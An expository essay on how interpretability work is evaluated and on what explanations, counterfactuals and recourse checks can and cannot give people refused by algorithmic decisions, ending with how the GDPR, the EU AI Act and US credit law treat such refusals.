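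The successes differ in how much they depend on human understanding. The grandmasters had to understand the chess concepts, because the purpose was to teach them those concepts. A program could have sorted the robot's training data without human supervision. Researchers count both as interpretability, so some of the field's successes are not evidence that people need explanations they can read.

Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers judge such work by whether it leads somebody to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. They want a paper to name the decision and who would make it, show that the result is good, and compare the method with ordinary alternatives as well as other interpretability methods. This is a demanding test, because on a benchmark called AxBench, rewording the prompt or training the model a little more often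 changed a language model's behaviour more effectively than adjusting its internals. By this standard, the 15 extra hazards that steering caught are little evidence of its usefulness until someone tests how many a better prompt would have caught.

They also ask for specificity, which means that a change should fix its target and leave other behaviour alone. Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling failed this test badly, because the model then missed more than half of the hazards it had previously detected.

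*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets three standards for claims about a model's internals. Such claims should be falsifiable, reproducible across repeated analyses and different data, and predictive of where the model will fail. In the paper's example of a claim that was not reproducible, researchers analysing chat conversations found a feature that seemed to control a model's refusals, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

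The paper rates four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Concept bottlenecks are rated "yes" for falsifiability, "maybe" for reproducibility and "no" for prediction. Probes do best on reproducibility, and attention maps fail all three standards. The ratings are a position paper's judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the experiments. Anyone can refute the claim that a model relies on its concepts by replacing them with Roman law terms.

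Few researchers work to such standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 recent papers on explainability and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% included a study with users. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about three quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful, but 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. An explanation may still prompt a useful idea when nobody knows whether it is accurate.

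The most ambitious plan for correcting models is the research agenda in Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. A family doctor who doubted a diagnosis, for example, would ask the system what had led to it, receive an answer in medical terms, and object in plain language. A program would then find the responsible part of the model, change it permanently and check for side effects. Barez wants users to be able to correct an answer, which he distinguishes from tracing it to its sources.

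One of the agenda's examples shows why permanent corrections are risky. A patient has a cough and feels short of breath after a long flight, and the model predicts a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model ignored the flight, and the example treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency. If the doctor's correction permanently made the model more likely to predict jet lag, it could harm patients the doctor never meets. The model would also need to be tested again after every permanent correction. Correcting one concept in a single prediction carries much less risk because it affects only that patient.

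### Five designs compared

The table assumes that the provider keeps the records an auditor needs. A person can fix a wrong input or overrule the output with any of these designs, so the correction column lists only additional ways to make corrections.

| Design | Can an auditor repeat a prediction? | Can a tester show it to be wrong? | What else can a person correct before use? | Can a person read it? |
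|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box with records and abstention | Yes | Yes, using outcomes or rules | Nothing inside the model, but doubtful cases go to a person | No |
| Black box with post hoc explanation | Yes, but the explanation may vary between runs | Yes, in the same ways; the explanation needs its own test | Nothing inside the model, though the explanation may reveal a wrong input | Only a summary, which may be inaccurate |
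| Concept bottleneck | Yes | Yes, and she can often check the concepts before the outcome is known | Any concept, but leakage can spoil the correction | The concepts, but not how the model arrived at them |
| Checkpointed model | Yes | Yes, and she can check each readable step | Any checkpoint, though so far only in small, specialised systems | The checkpoints, but not the computation between them |
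| Inherently interpretable model | Yes | Yes, and reading the model may reveal a suspect rule first | Any step of the calculation | Yes, all of it |

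## What a person affected by a prediction is owed

A radiologist who sees that a model has misread an X-ray can correct the reading, but the person a prediction describes usually learns only the result. Suppose a lender approves a loan when its model puts the chance of repayment above 80%. The model gives one applicant 75%, so the lender refuses her. She may want a correct decision, a way to get approved next time, grounds to challenge the refusal, or the reason for it. A lender can meet one of these wishes without meeting the others.

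### Whether the decision was correct

A lending decision can be correct about the person or correct on the evidence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate the two. A decision is correct about the person if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. It is correct on the evidence if the lender approves exactly when

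P(Y = 1 | X = x) > 0.8,

where x stands for the applicant's true details and Y is 1 if she repays.

Of 100 applicants whose true chance of repayment is 75%, about 75 would repay. Refusing them all is correct on the evidence, even though most of them would have repaid. The lender accepted such errors when it chose its threshold. The error is different if the applicant's true chance is 85% and the model gave 75% because her file lists a debt she has already paid off.

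A loan applicant can get a correct decision without an explanation of the model. The lender can test whether about 80% of people repay when the model gives them roughly an 80% chance of repaying, and the applicant can check her file for errors. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel propose regulation that makes validation the central requirement. This would improve decisions overall, but the applicant still wouldn't know from it whether the model was wrong about her.

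### The change that would reverse it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This tells her how the output depends on facts about her without describing the model's internal logic.

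To find one, a program can look for altered details x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered details, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far the altered details are from her real ones. A large λ makes reaching y′ matter more than staying close. The resulting counterfactual depends on how d weighs a year of age against £1,000 of income, and there is usually more than one way to reach y′. Wachter and colleagues therefore think several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one.

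They hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. A counterfactual does not guarantee the last of these, which is called recourse. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, give a small example with 150 past borrowers and two yes-or-no inputs: whether the person has applied before, and whether she is 60 or older. The most accurate model refuses only the 42 people for whom both answers are yes, although 15 of them would have repaid. Each of the 42 would have got the loan if she were under 60 or had never applied before, but she cannot change either fact.

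Sometimes an impossible change looks like good advice. Suppose a model approves loans for people who are under 60 and have held a bank account for at least three years. A woman of 58 has had hers for one year. The nearest counterfactual is that she would have got the loan if her account were two years older. Waiting two years, as this seems to advise, would not get her the loan, because she would then be 60.

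### Proving that no change will help

To prove that she has no recourse, a program has to check every combination of details she could reach. If only time can change her details, the combinations are (58, 1), (59, 2), (60, 3) and so on, where the first number is her age and the second is the age of her account. If the model accepts ages up to 100, there are 43 combinations. The program can query the model on each, and if the answer is always "refuse", she has no recourse. If she could also move between ten income bands, the program would have to check 430 combinations.

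Kothari and colleagues automate the check for recourse, which is whether an applicant could change a denial into an approval. People first specify the limits on what can change, such as that age never falls and that a longer account history makes the applicant older. The program then lists every combination of features the applicant could reach and queries the model on each one. A single approval proves that recourse exists and shows which changes would lead to it. If the program finds no approval but has not completed the list, it abstains.

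They tested this on three credit datasets. In one, with 5,842 people, 22% of those refused by a gradient-boosted tree model had no recourse, compared with 31% of those refused by a random forest that was about equally accurate. A lender could therefore leave fewer people without recourse by choosing the first model. For 42% of the people the gradient-boosted model refused, DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, suggested changes that broke the stated limits. When another program enforced only simple rules such as "this number cannot fall", about 99% of the people refused by a logistic regression seemed to have recourse, although 22% had none.

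The proof's reliability depends on its list of limits. Kothari and colleagues use indisputable limits that apply to everyone. A finding that someone has no recourse therefore still holds when limits specific to her life are added, because these can only remove options. A finding that she has recourse is weaker, since the route might require a job she cannot take while caring for a parent.

When inputs can take any value in a range, no program can list every combination. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) instead sample at random from the combinations a person could reach. If 299 samples in a row end in refusal, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reachable combinations would lead to approval. This is strong evidence that approval is hard to reach, but a few reachable combinations might still lead to it.

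Both checks need only queries, but they cover only the people whose details someone has entered. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights of a linear model to check whole groups at once. Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their income band, from 1 to 4, and subtracting twice the number of their past defaults, and approves scores above zero. Anyone with two or more defaults scores at most 4 − 4 = 0. If defaults stay on the record, nobody in this group can ever get a loan, including people who have not yet applied. Lawless and colleagues mention a British model for allocating donor livers that ruled out all young patients, however ill they were. Checking whole groups could reveal such a fault before anyone used the model.

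A lender that finds that some people have no recourse can also change the model. *CERBO* (2026) describes a way to train gradient-boosted trees so that a requested share of people have recourse.

A result such as "no change open to her leads to approval" is an explanation in the broad sense, because it is a readable statement about how the model behaves, though it may not meet a stricter definition. With a counterfactual, the applicant can also see why the lender refused her rather than approved her. But both are also tested facts about inputs and outputs. Anyone with query access can confirm a counterfactual by running the model twice, and neither the person who finds it nor the person who receives it has to know how the model combines its inputs. The disagreement over what makes an explanation faithful largely does not affect such claims, because it is clear exactly which outputs would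 show them to be false.

Another weakness of recourse is that an applicant can change the prediction without improving the outcome it predicts. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring this. The applicant in Ustun and colleagues' example could win approval by going from five credit cards to three, but that may not make her any more likely to repay. If many people do the same, the number of cards will also become a worse guide to who repays, and the lender may change its model.

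*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) points out that recourse involves two decisions about the same person, and that conditions may change between them. An applicant who is advised to raise her income to £45,000, and does so over three years, may by then have a new illness or a new child. The paper shows that a lender can estimate the effects of such advice from ordinary records if it assumes that certain things about a person stay stable between the two decisions. If it also has records of the same people before and after they followed the advice, it can test the statistical model behind the estimate. An explanation of the lending model cannot replace either kind of record.

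### What it takes to challenge a decision

A loan applicant can seek recourse, which means accepting the decision and trying to change her circumstances, or she can contest the decision because she thinks the lender got it wrong. Many researchers have assumed that explanations help with both, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of explanation are little help in contesting a decision.

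Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, and she learns that £30,100 would have been enough. She objects that people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at £30,100. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for anchors, which are sets of conditions that nearly always produce the same decision in similar cases. When such an explanation conflicts with a sound rule of thumb, it shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make errors somewhere, so the lender has little reason to reverse her refusal.

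They propose three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the applicant's file. If she can prove the correct value, and the model approves her when someone enters it, the lender has to reverse its decision or doubt its own model. She needs to see her data and run the model again, but does not need to know how it works.

A person affected by a prediction can also offer evidence that the model did not use. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she might show her teacher early drafts. A loan applicant might show a contract for a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, ideal predictions based on more evidence lead to no more wrong decisions than ideal predictions based on less. But in practice the lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so the lender and the applicant have to argue about how much it should count.

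The third kind of evidence comes from other models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that perform equally well, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If her details warrant approval, the 60 are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, the 40 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, which seems too strong. The 40% describes the lender's choice of model, not the refusal itself. If her details warrant refusal, the model that refused her was right, however many other models would have approved her. But the disagreement shows that the answer depended partly on something arbitrary, such as a random seed, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case.

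Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set the standard at this lower level. They think information is enough for a challenge if it shows a serious possibility of error that warrants a review. They write that a model's uncertainty about a case "is not really an explanation" but can still help someone argue for a reversal.

They are more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, mainly because they also consider discrimination. A rejected job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white has strong grounds for a challenge, even though he can't change his race. Programs that look for recourse leave out inputs that a person can't change. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to support both a challenge and recourse.

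It is also hard to know which counterfactuals to ask for. A model might reject a black woman even if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man, so someone has to test changes together as well as separately. With ten yes-or-no inputs that the employer has no right to use, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets of changes to test. The employer could also disclose only the counterfactuals that make it look good.

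Huang and Grote would let applicants choose a limited number of queries themselves, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the model. The limit is needed because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private data about other people. A query about race will not reveal discrimination if the model does not use race as an input but discriminates through postcodes.

Even the right counterfactual can be a slow way to find a mistake. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would reveal the error, but she might receive one about something else. It would be easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

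### Disputing reasons that nobody can see

The opposing view is that people cannot dispute reasoning they cannot see. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) write that designers and policymakers commonly assume an explanation gives people the information they need to challenge a decision. They interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, who discussed cases such as a French algorithm that flags possible welfare fraud. The experts thought that explanations and the ability to contest decisions make each other more effective. The interviews do not show whether people who receive explanations win more of their challenges.

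The view is most convincing when the fault lies in the lender's rule. Suppose the applicant's file is accurate, she has nothing to add, and all 100 models refuse her because many people in her neighbourhood have failed to repay. She may think it unfair to hold her neighbours' debts against her, but she can object only if she knows that the lender did so. She could find out by changing the postcode in a query, but only if she already suspected that it mattered. If the lender gave her a short statement of the main reasons, she would know without having to guess.

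To make this argument, she needs a readable account of what counted against her, but not of how the model computed its output. She may also want that account for its own sake, even if she doesn't plan to change or challenge anything, and by definition only an explanation can satisfy that wish. If the model made the decision, the explanation must also be true of the model. A plausible explanation based on facts about her finances that didn't affect the output would give her a possible reason for the refusal, but not the lender's actual reason.

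### What the law requires

European and American laws differ in which of these things they give a refused applicant.

| Law | An account of the model? | The main reasons? | A chance of review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, in plain terms | Yes, as part of that account | No, but it supports Article 22 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Only of the system's role in the decision | Yes, the "main elements" | No |
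| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Yes | No |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

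Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the CJEU decided otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the credit agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

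The court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it, which is a legal version of the opposing view. It ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A lender can work that out by querying the model. A company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

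The woman's case also shows why an explanation needs checking. The agency had told her that it weighted certain data about her equally, but nobody outside the agency could verify this. An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the woman could test this claim.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to the evidence they recommend, including the chance to try other inputs and information about how much equally good models disagree. The GDPR's text clearly includes the right to see and correct one's own data. The rest is Freiesleben and colleagues' interpretation, and the 2025 judgment did not decide whether it is correct.

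Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

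The date from which Article 86 applies is open to dispute. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that an amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and a lender could argue that until they apply there is no high-risk system for an applicant to ask about.

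In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give her the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that her score was too low. For a points-based score, one method the official commentary suggests is to choose the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed. A model that doesn't add up points has no such figures, so the lender needs another method, and different methods may select different reasons.

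The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, wrote in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decision. In a 2023 circular, the bureau added that lenders may not pick the nearest item from a sample checklist when it does not reflect the real reason. The bureau can withdraw these circulars, which are its interpretation of the law, but the statute would still require specific reasons.

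This requirement rules out some black boxes, but the applicant may still learn very little from the notice. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against her. She also gets no right to have a person reconsider the decision. If the lender relied on a credit report, though, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a free copy and dispute errors in it.
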